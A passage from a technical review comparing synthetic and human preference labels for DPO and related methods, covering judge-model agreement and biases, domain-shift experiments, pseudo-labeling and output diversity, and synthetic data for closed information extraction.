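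|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drainage reply | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| List of tips | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| "Ask a garden center" | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Fertilizer reply | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 |

The drainage reply becomes the chosen answer by a narrow margin. If the list of tips had scored two points higher on truthfulness, the order would reverse. The conversion also discards the size of the difference, so DPO treats the 0.25 gap between drainage and tips exactly like the 1.75 gap between drainage and fertilizer.

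Cui and colleagues checked the scores by training a reward model on them and testing how well it predicted human choices in four other datasets. It was right 66.8 percent of the time on average. They then added human-labeled training data, including data from three of the four datasets. This mainly helped on those three, where accuracy rose by four to seven points. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, accuracy rose only from 65.1 to 65.2 percent.

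### Fourteen datasets and one model

The comparison of 14 datasets by Ivison and colleagues is two years old but remains the broadest case for synthetic preferences. They ran DPO on each dataset separately, starting from Tülu 2 13B after SFT, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks covering factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

| Training data | Source of labels | Pairs | Factuality | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Average, all six groups |
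|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 55.4 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 55.7 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 54.7 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 55.2 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, human version | People | 9,686 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
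| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 version | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 55.3 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Nectar and UltraFeedback performed best, although HH-RLHF and HelpSteer beat the smaller synthetic sets. The gains were largest in truthfulness and instruction following. Factuality stayed within a point of its starting score on every dataset, so the model learned few if any new facts from these pairs.

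UltraFeedback's lead does not depend on its size or on having good answers. When Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, HH-RLHF scored 57.8 and Nectar 58.4. With 10,000 pairs each, UltraFeedback answers from strong, mid-strength and weak models gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. They conclude that GPT-4's choices between answers matter more than the strength of the models that wrote them.

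That still doesn't show that GPT-4 chooses better than people, because the human datasets had different prompts and answers. AlpacaFarm comes closest to a fair comparison, but its GPT-4 version, which led by 0.7 points, also had twice as many pairs. The way people give their judgments may matter as much as who gives them. HelpSteer's annotators scored each aspect separately, and its 9,270 pairs did as well as 158,530 pairs from HH-RLHF, whose labelers picked the better reply.

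### Comparisons since 2025

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of comparison with newer models, holding the training settings constant and averaging scores across 14 benchmarks. UltraFeedback raised Llama 3.1 8B from 50.1 to 51.4, and HelpSteer raised it to 50.4. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 56.6 to 58.4 with UltraFeedback and to 57.0 with HelpSteer. However, HelpSteer is much smaller, and a judge model rated 35 percent of its prompts as average or worse. Its size may matter less than its prompt quality, since Qi and colleagues found that a well-chosen tenth of a preference dataset beat the whole in over two thirds of cases.

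Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels with an independent reward model. Its rankings matched only 70 to 80 percent of the labels in both UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, and HelpSteer, which people labeled. By that measure, GPT-4's labels were no more accurate than people's, though some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes.

The strongest evidence for human labels comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models. The researchers started from a reward model trained on a small, clean dataset and added preference pairs from public sources. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone decided which new pairs to keep, and by 2.3 points when people decided.

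A second experiment varied what the human annotators could consult. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. The gain grew to 1.1 when they also received model-written notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other language models, for instance to check facts or run code. Quick human labels were barely better than AI ones, and much of the human advantage came from careful checking with AI help. Liu and colleagues did not report giving the judge models the same tools. They also measured the gains in reward models, so it is uncertain how much would carry over to a policy trained with DPO.

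### How often judges and people agree

Raw agreement can mislead, because two labelers who both usually favor the same side will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected if both labelers kept their overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3 percent of samples and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9 percent. Their kappas were much further apart, at 0.44 and 0.27. Working backwards, chance alone would have given GPT-5-Thinking 56 percent and Gemini 64.

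Agreement between AI and human labels varies widely with the task, and the tasks differ across studies. Cui and colleagues had students compare chat answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used replies to engineering and cooking questions. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) covers conversations in dementia care, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covers the narrower task of deciding whether an answer violates a given rule. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the labelers classified how models respond when a user disagrees with them.

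| Task | Judge model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers (Cui and colleagues) | 59.7% | 54.7–58.1% |
| Engineering and cooking questions (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62–80% | 69–77% |
| Dementia care (*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*) | 81.3% with the majority, κ = 0.64 | – |
| Rule violations (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 86.7%, κ = 0.71 | κ within 0.05 of the judge's |
| Reactions to disagreement (*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*) | κ = 0.52 | κ = 0.54 |

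In the study of chat answers, ties counted as a third option, so random agreement would be 33 percent. GPT-4 matched the majority of the three annotators 68.6 percent of the time, more often than it matched any one of them.

When people disagree, no judge can match all of them. If two annotators agree on 75 percent of pairs, and each independently departs from a shared preference equally often, then each follows that preference about 85 percent of the time. Even a perfect judge would match a single annotator no more often than that, so an agreement rate of 80 percent can be close to the maximum.

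Two AI judges can agree with users equally often and still produce very different labels. Suppose each contradicts users on a fifth of all pairs. The first makes its errors at random, so any kind of pair still gets the right label four times out of five, and DPO can still learn the right preference. The second is wrong whenever a short correct answer is paired with a long incorrect one, and right otherwise. DPO on its labels will learn to prefer the long incorrect answers.

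Real judges seem to make some errors of the second kind. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports that they occasionally reward fluent but poorly supported claims that people mark down, especially claims about obscure subjects. Adding more judges may not help if they share such errors. In *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with each other on more than 90 percent of 300 pairs, while people agreed on nearly 80 percent. In the co-scientist study, a majority vote of three judge models matched the experts 69.2 percent of the time, less often than GPT-5-Thinking did alone.

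Better reasoning makes AI judges more reliable in some cases. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct response from a difficult pair, Liu and colleagues list scores of 59.8 percent for GPT-4o and 86.2 percent for the reasoning model o3-mini. The improvement may be smaller on matters of taste, where people don't agree on a right answer.

### What judges favor

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the best-known biases. Position bias favors an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. Verbosity bias favors longer answers, and self-preference favors the judge's own. Randomizing the order of the answers keeps position bias from consistently helping one model, but it can't remove a preference for a property of the text, such as length.

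These biases differ from judge to judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Claude and GPT-4o penalized filler but still favored complete answers over cut-off ones, while the Gemini and Llama judges favored length regardless of content. Judges did not uniformly favor their own model family. Changing the judge can therefore change what DPO learns, even with the same prompts and answers.

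A subtler problem arises when the model that supplied training data, or a relative of it, later judges the trained model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Mistral 7B on answers from different models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had those models judge the results. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student, the copy trained on its answers, a win rate of 60 percent, and Gemini gives that student 40 percent. GPT-4o's figure is 20 percent above the average of the two. The leakage score averages this excess with the corresponding one for Gemini and its student.

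Training a student model on a judge's preference labels passes on some of the judge's taste, but much less than training it on the judge's answers. Li and colleagues scored how much judges favored the students trained on their data. The score was 23.6 percent after SFT on the judges' own answers and 5.2 percent after DPO with GPT-4o or Gemini supplying only the preferences. For a student with an average win rate of 50 percent, a score of 5.2 percent means a win rate of about 52.6 percent from the related judge and 47.4 percent from the other.

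In further tests on the SFT models, much of the bias came from surface features. Rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut one leakage score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, although the judges were poor at recognizing answers from their own student models.

A judge can have a low leakage score and still be biased, because the score compares one judge with another. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had a score of almost zero, which would happen if neither was biased or if both had the same bias. Li and colleagues therefore also used human judgments, on pairs where one answer came from a model they class as GPT-4's student, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly favored the student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favored the other model. Correcting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

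### Sending the hard pairs to people

If a judge model is right about most pairs, people can spend their time on the rest. The difficulty is finding those pairs without labeling everything by hand. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find them with a reward model:

1. A language model labels every pair, following a description of the task and the user's preferences.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
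3. The reward model scores the same pairs, and the program sorts them by how strongly it agrees with each label.
4. Labels with strong agreement stay as they are. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, the program reverses the label.
5. People label pairs from the uncertain region in between, starting next to the ones the program reversed.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, and the cycle repeats.

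The method works because a reward model learns the patterns that dominate its training data. If the judge handles most basil questions well but sometimes wrongly prefers a long list, those few labels will conflict with the rest. But a bias that runs through the whole dataset would become the dominant pattern, and the sorting would put the biased labels among the most reliable. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people to check a sample of under 0.1 percent of the data, taken from the region of strong agreement. That should catch a judge that has misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a moderate preference for length.

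On HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries, Xu and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of full human labeling with 6 to 7 percent of the human work. Models trained with DPO on the resulting data outperformed those trained on fully human-labeled data. Xu and colleagues credit the careful selection of pairs, which is plausible, since single human labels are noisy and selection can leave out some of the doubtful ones.

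Liu and colleagues give a judge model examples of human labels. Before the model labels a pair, a program finds similar pairs that people have already labeled and adds them to the model's instructions. This raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points compared with unaided AI labels. Having people label the pairs was more effective, but one human label could guide many AI labels.

### Benchmark scores and users' preferences

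Preference labels can improve a model's test scores without reflecting what users like. Djuhera and colleagues used 14 tests of subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, none of which has people judge which of two answers is better. Ivison and colleagues included AlpacaEval, which does compare answers, but its judge is a version of GPT-4, the model that labeled UltraFeedback. Some of UltraFeedback's lead in instruction following could therefore come from biases that the judge and the labeler share. The effect is probably modest if Li and colleagues' result for DPO applies here, and it can't explain the gain in truthfulness, which was measured by a different test.

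Of the 14 datasets, the two made from Chatbot Arena votes come closest to real users' preferences, yet training on them produced the two lowest average scores because safety scores fell. On the other five groups of tests, the 2023 votes raise the average from 49.8 to 52.2. HH-RLHF reaches only 51.1 with almost eight times as many pairs, though UltraFeedback still leads with 54.8. Whether the Arena votes are good training data depends on how much weight a developer gives to safety, which the developer can't determine from users' votes.

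Cui and colleagues did ask people about a finished model. They had tuned it by reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and some human-labeled data. Three annotators compared its answers with those of older OpenAI models, and so did two judge models. The table gives its win rates on the 266 pairs where at least two annotators agreed:

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
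|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| People | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |

People liked the model, and GPT-4's average was only three points from theirs because its errors largely canceled out. GPT-4 was 11 points below the human ratings on Evol-Instruct and almost 15 above them on UltraChat. The annotators were students rating responses to prompts they had not written, and they did not rate a model tuned only on human labels for comparison.

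A direct test would collect preference labels from both users and a judge model on the same set of answers to real users' prompts. Developers would run DPO once on each set of labels, then have new users compare the two models blind. AlpacaFarm provides human and GPT-4 labels for such a test, but Ivison and colleagues compared the resulting models only on benchmarks.

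## What happens when DPO is tested on a different kind of text

A benchmark average mixes many kinds of text, so it can't show how much of what a model learned from one kind carries over to another. Researchers measure this by tuning a model on one kind of text and scoring it on both. The original DPO experiments included one such test, which used news articles to test a model tuned on Reddit posts. In 2026, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras extended this test to newer models, more tasks and five training methods, and tried several ways of preparing a model for the new text.

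### Three tasks, two models, five methods

Each task has a source domain with human preference labels and a target domain without them.

| Task | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit posts (92,000 preference pairs) | CNN/DailyMail news articles (287,000 examples) |
| Question answering | The Reddit forum AskEngineers | The Reddit forum AskCulinary |
| Safety | Requests about cybercrime (12,300 pairs) | Requests about violence and physical harm (6,800 examples) |

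In the first two tasks, people wrote the posts, articles and questions in both domains. The study therefore tests a change of domain within human-written text and uses synthetic data only as one way to adapt the model.

Karouzos and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They compared three offline methods (DPO, KTO and ORPO), which learn from a fixed dataset, with two online ones, PPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need PPO's critic. All runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Outside the safety task, training made a single pass over the data, and β was 0.1 for DPO. In the study's later version, DPO's learning rate is more than ten times KTO's, so differences between methods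 may partly reflect their settings.

For summaries and forum questions, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano compared each output with a human text, with the two shown in random order. The human text was the summary that came with the post or article, or the forum reply that voters had preferred. A win rate of 50 percent means that GPT-5-nano picked the tested model's outputs as often as the human texts.

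The later version adds a safety task, which uses an OpenAI moderation model instead. Requests average about 25 tokens in both domains, so the domains differ mainly in the type of harm. A moderation model can flag a harmful answer, but it can't distinguish a bare refusal from one that also offers safe help.

### From Reddit posts to news

The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B on summarization, with all preference data from Reddit.

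| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO without SFT | 85.2% | 38.3% | 46.9 |
| SFT on Reddit, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT on Reddit, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT on Reddit, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

How much of DPO's gain carried over to news depends on the labels of the two DPO rows, which may be swapped. The labels here follow the first version of the study, whose table lists the run without SFT first for KTO and ORPO but second for DPO. If they are correct, adding DPO to SFT raised the news score by 22 points, about as much as PPO and GRPO did. If they are swapped, it raised the Reddit score by 26 points and the news score by only 2, so hardly any of the gain carried over. Either way, DPO widened the gap that SFT had left.

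Other runs don't have this problem. In these, the team included news summaries in the SFT data, then ran DPO on the Reddit preferences alone. The next table shows how many points DPO added to the SFT model's win rates.

| SFT data before DPO | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and news mixed | +26.2 | +11.2 | +46.3 | +26.5 |
| News | +1.6 | +1.9 | +51.4 | +22.2 |
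| News, then Reddit | +24.7 | +9.2 | – | – |

Whenever DPO raised the Reddit score by a large amount, the news score rose by 37 to 57 percent of that amount. Both models evidently learned something from the preferences about Reddit summaries that was also useful for news.

The human summaries of news are probably harder to beat than those of Reddit posts, so not all of the remaining gap is a failure to transfer. After SFT on news alone, Llama still scored 66.2 percent on Reddit and 54.9 percent on news, although a model fine-tuned only on news summaries should not be better at summarizing Reddit posts.

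The results are also erratic. After SFT on Reddit only, DPO on the same Reddit pairs left OLMo near 41 percent in both domains. After the other two kinds of SFT, the same DPO step left it at about 90 percent on Reddit. Llama scored 54.9 percent on news after SFT on news alone, but only 35.2 percent after SFT on Reddit and then news. Karouzos and colleagues take the Llama result as a sign that late adaptation damages summarization skills learned earlier. It could also be chance, since each setting seems to have been run only once.

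### From engineering to cooking

The gap nearly disappears on forum questions. After SFT and DPO on engineering questions, Llama scored 60.7 percent on engineering and 61.5 percent on cooking. But SFT alone had given 60.7 and 60.1 percent, so DPO added nothing on engineering and there was no gain to transfer to cooking.

OLMo's small gap between the two domains does not show how much its cooking score fell. In all three runs that began with SFT on human-written answers, DPO on engineering preferences lowered the cooking score by 7 to 9 points and the engineering score by only 1 to 3. The SFT models had been better at cooking than at engineering, so the loss mostly brought the two scores closer together. Karouzos and colleagues call this task largely insensitive to domain shift, which fits Llama's results better than OLMo's.

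Some effects don't appear in the scores. One user asked why recipes call for chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The Llama model tuned on engineering questions generated an explanation that juices run off the pan, smoke and can start a fire, and that vegetables soak up the fat. A model with cooking answers in its SFT data generated one about stock and gravy. Karouzos and colleagues report that automated judges often rate both styles as helpful, and warn that win rates may reflect confidence and structure more than a fitting tone.

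*TPO* (2026), which proposes a more robust form of DPO, distinguishes shifts between groups, shifts in the prompts within a group, and shifts in what that group prefers. Moving from engineering to cooking mainly changes the prompts, because a clear and direct reply is useful on both forums. Moving to news would be harder because it also changes what makes a good summary. News highlights are formal and dense, with the main facts first, and a model can't learn that style from the Reddit preferences.

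### Offline and online methods

Researchers had reason to expect online methods to transfer better than DPO. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared SFT with RLHF on summarization and instruction following, using OPT and LLaMA models. RLHF generalized better to new inputs, and its advantage grew as those inputs became less like the training data. It also made a model's answers to the same prompt much less varied. The usual reason to expect better transfer, given in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), is that DPO fits only a fixed set of pairs while online methods also train on the model's own outputs.

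Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods reach the highest scores on the source domain but transfer poorly. The gaps support this more clearly than the target scores do. These are the win rates on news after preference tuning on Reddit:

| Model and SFT data | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Reddit | 58.1% (or 38.3%) | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Llama, Reddit and news | 68.5% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
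| Llama, news | 56.8% | 60.1% | 63.1% |
| OLMo, Reddit | 41.7% | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| OLMo, Reddit and news | 66.9% | 42.9% | 55.9% |
| OLMo, news | 60.4% | 43.0% | 52.1% |

The figure in parentheses applies if the study's first version swapped the two DPO rows by mistake. After mixed SFT, DPO has the widest gap of the three methods on Llama, at 19.2 points, but also the best news score by almost 8 points. In that case, DPO is the best choice for a developer whose users want news summaries. The gap is wide because DPO's Reddit score is even higher, which doesn't harm those users.

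PPO's negative gap on Llama partly reflects a drop on Reddit, the domain whose prompts it trained on. PPO lowered the Reddit score from 59.6 to 44.3 percent while raising the news score. Because the model got worse on its own training domain, something probably went wrong in the reinforcement learning, perhaps in the reward model. GRPO is a better example of stable transfer because it improved Llama on both domains after Reddit SFT.

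The SFT data often mattered more than the preference-tuning method. Adding news summaries to the SFT data raised Llama's news score from 36.1 to 57.3 percent before any preference tuning. KTO and ORPO then lowered the score slightly, to 55.4 and 57.0 percent. PPO raised it by less than a point, GRPO by 3.4 points and DPO by 11.2.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) obtained better results for DPO. They tuned LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, on a mixture of general instructions and safety data, then scored factuality, safety, conciseness and other qualities separately instead of asking which answer was better overall.

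All the methods were about equally factual on prompts like those in training. On unfamiliar prompts, which included harder instructions and Reddit posts to summarize, DPO and KTO did best and SFT did worst. DPO and PPO scored highest on safety, while ORPO's safety score dropped sharply on new kinds of harmful requests. PPO best balanced conciseness with suggesting safe alternatives to harmful requests.

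Llama-3.1-70B did most of the judging. Expert annotators agreed with it on 81 percent of 1,920 answers, with agreement ranging from 98 percent for safety to 63 percent for conciseness. For the new safety prompts, the same model had drafted the reference answers, which people then corrected, so it was partly comparing the tuned models' answers with its own writing. This overlap might lower every method's score, but there is no obvious reason it would favor DPO.

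Janiak and colleagues suggest that the win rates in earlier work mix factual accuracy with style and brevity. A DPO model could remain factually accurate on unfamiliar text and still lose comparisons because it writes in the wrong style. The training data may also matter. Whatever the tuning method, a model tuned on many kinds of instructions should transfer better than one tuned only to summarize Reddit posts, because its training data is more varied.

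### Pseudo-labeling the target domain

Developers often have plenty of text from the domain they care about but no preferences for it. Pseudo-labeling uses a stronger model, the teacher, to make the missing pairs. Karouzos and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the teacher:

1. Take a prompt from the target domain, such as a news article to summarize.
2. Ask the teacher for three answers, with instructions to be accurate, comprehensive, well structured and suitably concise.
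3. Mark each of the teacher's answers as chosen and the original human answer as rejected.
4. Run SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO on the pairs.

For the online methods, the team instead fitted a reward model to the pairs and used it to score the policy's own answers.

The method labels each pair without comparing the two answers. On a gardening forum, it would mark the drainage reply as rejected if a forum member had written it, even if the teacher had recommended more water. It also needs an existing human answer for every prompt, so the target domain is "unlabeled" only in that it has no preference labels.

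The method produced by far the highest scores in the study. The table compares it with ordinary SFT on the human-written news summaries, again for Llama.

| Training on news | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human summaries | 66.2% | 54.9% |
| SFT on the teacher's summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| SFT, then DPO on pseudo-labeled pairs | 95.8% | 78.5% |
| SFT with a tenth of the teacher's data | 92.8% | 83.7% |
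| SFT, then DPO, with a tenth of the pairs | 96.3% | 77.1% |

Cutting the data by 90 percent made almost no difference to the results on news, so a developer might need to pay for only a small number of teacher answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that having data from the right domain matters more than having a lot of it.

The gain comes from SFT, however. Adding DPO lowered Llama's news score by about 5 points, and no other preference method raised it above the SFT score. OLMo gained a little from DPO, from 70.5 to 72.3 percent. These results are good evidence for imitating a strong model on target prompts, but they offer little support for using DPO on synthetic pairs. SFT had probably already taught the student to write like the teacher, so DPO could do little more than move its writing further from human summaries.

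The gains were smaller and less consistent on forum questions. On cooking, Llama scored 76.0 percent after SFT on the teacher's answers and 64.9 percent after SFT on human answers. OLMo scored 66.7 percent with either set of answers.

### Better summaries or a taste for machine style?

The training label always favors the teacher's answer over the human one, and in the test a model gets a point whenever the judge prefers its answer to the human one. A student could therefore raise its score by learning whatever separates machine text from human text, including features that no reader cares about. This is the same fixed-pair bias as in delta learning, but here the test may reward the shortcut instead of exposing it.

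To check the labels, Karouzos and colleagues showed GPT-5-nano a sample of 200 pseudo-labeled pairs. It preferred the teacher's text 96.5 percent of the time on news and 97.5 percent on cooking. They take this to confirm that the pairs carry a useful signal. But GPT-5-nano also judged the finished models, so the check mostly predicts the test result. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would win about 96.5 percent of comparisons on news whether or not people liked its summaries.

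The scores on Reddit posts are another reason for doubt. Using the teacher's news summaries instead of human ones in SFT raised the news score by 28 points and the Reddit score by 30, although neither model had trained on Reddit summaries. The gap between the two scores barely changed, from 11.3 to 12.3 points. If the teacher had mainly taught the student how to write news summaries, the news score should have risen more than the Reddit score. The student seems to have learned a way of writing that beats human text in both domains.

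That way of writing could also be better. Some of the human references are weak. The reference reply to the turkey question recommends putting potatoes under the bird but doesn't say what the vegetables are for. The student's answer is stiff but more useful, because it says that the vegetables add flavor and moisture. A 70-billion-parameter model may well summarize a long post better than its author did in a hurry. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the win rates can't distinguish between them.

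The study checked its judge, GPT-5-nano, against human ratings. Five volunteers rated answers to forum questions, with three people rating each of 60 pairs per forum. GPT-5-nano agreed with individual volunteers about as often as they agreed with each other. But agreement among the volunteers was weak after correcting for chance (average kappa was 0.25 on engineering and 0.30 on cooking), so this is only weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

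There was no such check for summaries, where pseudo-labeling had its largest gains. Karouzos and colleagues point to earlier human checks of summaries, but those tested GPT-4. They also report agreement by forum and not by training method, so readers can't tell from the figures whether the judge rated the pseudo-labeled models higher than people would. The preference leakage that Li and colleagues measured between related models is less of a concern here because the teacher and the judge come from different companies, but different model families can still favor the same tidy structure.

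In a small addition to the experiment, raters could compare news summaries from the pseudo-labeled model directly with those from the model tuned on mixed human data, without using a human reference. This could answer much of the question.

### What happens to variety

Pseudo-labeling also made the outputs far more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama model write 16 summaries of each of 500 texts and measured how much the summaries differed. Semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings, vectors that represent meaning. Syntactic diversity measures how many different word sequences the summaries contain, corrected for length.

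| Training | News win rate | Semantic diversity | Syntactic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 36.1% | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 57.3% | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| SFT on Reddit and news, then DPO on Reddit | 68.5% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| SFT on the teacher's summaries | 83.4% | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| SFT, then DPO on pseudo-labeled pairs | 78.5% | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| SFT, then GRPO on pseudo-labeled data | 80.2% | 0.25 | 0.62 |

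Karouzos and colleagues describe a trade-off between transfer and diversity. They call the result of pseudo-labeling "mode collapse", meaning that the model produces only a few kinds of output. Diversity was just as low after SFT on the teacher's text, so DPO did not cause the collapse.

Low variety among summaries of the same article is not necessarily bad. All 16 should report the same facts, and the pseudo-labeled models' summaries contradicted each other less often. Similarity across articles is more worrying. After pseudo-labeling and DPO, the model used the same template for articles about food trends, tourism on a Greek island and the rules of football. Each summary opened with the article's topic, moved to what the author argues or advises, and ended with further recommendations from the article, a structure that suits an opinion column better than most news.

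The last row of the table suggests that the trade-off is not fixed. GRPO came within about 3 points of the best news score with more than three times the semantic diversity of SFT or DPO. It learned from the same teacher's preferences but trained on the policy's own summaries. Online methods do not guarantee variety, though. With Reddit data only, semantic diversity was 0.21 for PPO, 0.24 for DPO and 0.35 for GRPO.

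Karouzos and colleagues recommend pseudo-labeling for constrained, high-stakes tasks that need reliable output, and mixed SFT with online reinforcement learning where variety matters. Their summarization results don't fully support the first recommendation, because they show that the pseudo-labeled summaries are consistent and that GPT-5-nano rates them highly, but don't directly test whether the summaries are accurate. The team also warns that a student model can inherit its teacher's errors and write confidently in the style of the target domain without getting the facts right.

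## Moving an information extraction model from synthetic to natural text

Šakota and West (2025), in *Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting*, tested a move from synthetic to natural text, whereas the summarization and forum tests by Karouzos and colleagues moved models between kinds of human-written text. They trained a model, BoostIE, on machine-written passages, tuned it with DPO on sentences from Wikipedia, and scored it on both kinds of text. The task is information extraction, where the output is a list of facts that annotators can mark as right or wrong. A judge's preference for tidy prose therefore can't inflate the scores, though it may have inflated those for summaries.

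### From a sentence to a list of facts

Closed information extraction takes a passage and returns every fact in it that a given knowledge base can express. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object. For example, Wikipedia describes the Samsung Galaxy Xcover 3 as an Android smartphone produced by Samsung Electronics, which gives two facts:

- Samsung Galaxy Xcover 3 – operating system – Android
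- Samsung Galaxy Xcover 3 – manufacturer – Samsung Electronics

In closed information extraction, every entity and relation name must come from the knowledge base, here a part of Wikidata with about 2.6 million entities and 888 relations. A model that writes "made by" instead of "manufacturer" therefore gets the fact wrong.

Precision (P) is the share of the model's facts that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the passage's facts that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

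$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If a passage contains four facts and the model returns three, two of them right, precision is 67 percent, recall is 50 percent and F1 is 57 percent. Micro scores pool the facts from all passages, so common relations dominate. Macro scores average the scores for each relation, so a rare relation counts as much as a common one. A model that finds all 90 "country" facts and none of the 10 "mouth of the watercourse" facts has a micro recall of 90 percent and a macro recall of 50 percent.

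### Generating text to fit the facts

Annotating text for this task by hand is slow, because annotators would need to know the whole catalog of entities and relations. REBEL, the largest earlier dataset, was instead built automatically from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. Hyperlinks identified the entities, and Wikidata supplied the facts connecting them. A language model then filtered out facts the text did not seem to support.

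Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, found serious faults in REBEL. Its most common relation appears 716,679 times and its median relation only 34 times. In a sample of 50 texts, REBEL listed just 29 percent of the facts that annotators found, and 44 percent of the facts it did list were not in the text. The 44 percent figure may be too high, because the crowdworkers behind it agreed only weakly with each other, and when hired students checked 360 other REBEL texts, only 7 percent of the listed facts were wrong. But those texts were easier cases, hand-picked for containing facts that a model could extract, and REBEL still missed at least 39 percent of the facts in them.

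The language models of 2023 could not produce better labels directly, because they did not know Wikidata's exact names. They could do the reverse task, though, so the team started from the facts:

1. Sample a small set of connected facts from Wikidata, favoring rare entities and relations.
2. Ask an OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, to write a short text that expresses these facts and no others.
3. Train a small model to recover the facts from the text.

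This produced 1.8 million examples and a series of models called SynthIE. The labels fit the text much better than REBEL's do, but the text is less natural. For example, Wikipedia describes Pix Brook, a stream in England, by the towns it flows through. The generated version calls it a tributary of the River Hiz in Hertfordshire and adds that Hertfordshire borders Bedfordshire, because the border was on the list of facts.

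Josifoski and colleagues compared SynthIE with a model of the same size and design but trained on REBEL. They called this model GenIE, after the earlier system from *GenIE* (2021). The natural text in this table is the set of 360 hand-checked REBEL texts.

| Model | Micro F1, synthetic | Micro F1, natural | Macro F1, synthetic | Macro F1, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthIE (synthetic training text) | 74.9 | 48.1 | 77.9 | 33.1 |
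| GenIE (natural training text) | 30.4 | 62.2 | 12.1 | 33.3 |

Each model does better on the kind of text it was trained on. On natural text, the two tie on macro F1 because GenIE's advantage comes from the common relations that make up most of REBEL.

### BoostIE's two passes

SynthIE uses constrained decoding, which lets the model write only names that exist in the knowledge base. This corrects small slips, such as "produces" in place of the official "product or material produced". It also causes errors when the text mentions someone the knowledge base lacks. Given a passage about Carol Dollard, a former PepsiCo employee with no entry, SynthIE wrote that Carol Douglas worked for PepsiCo.

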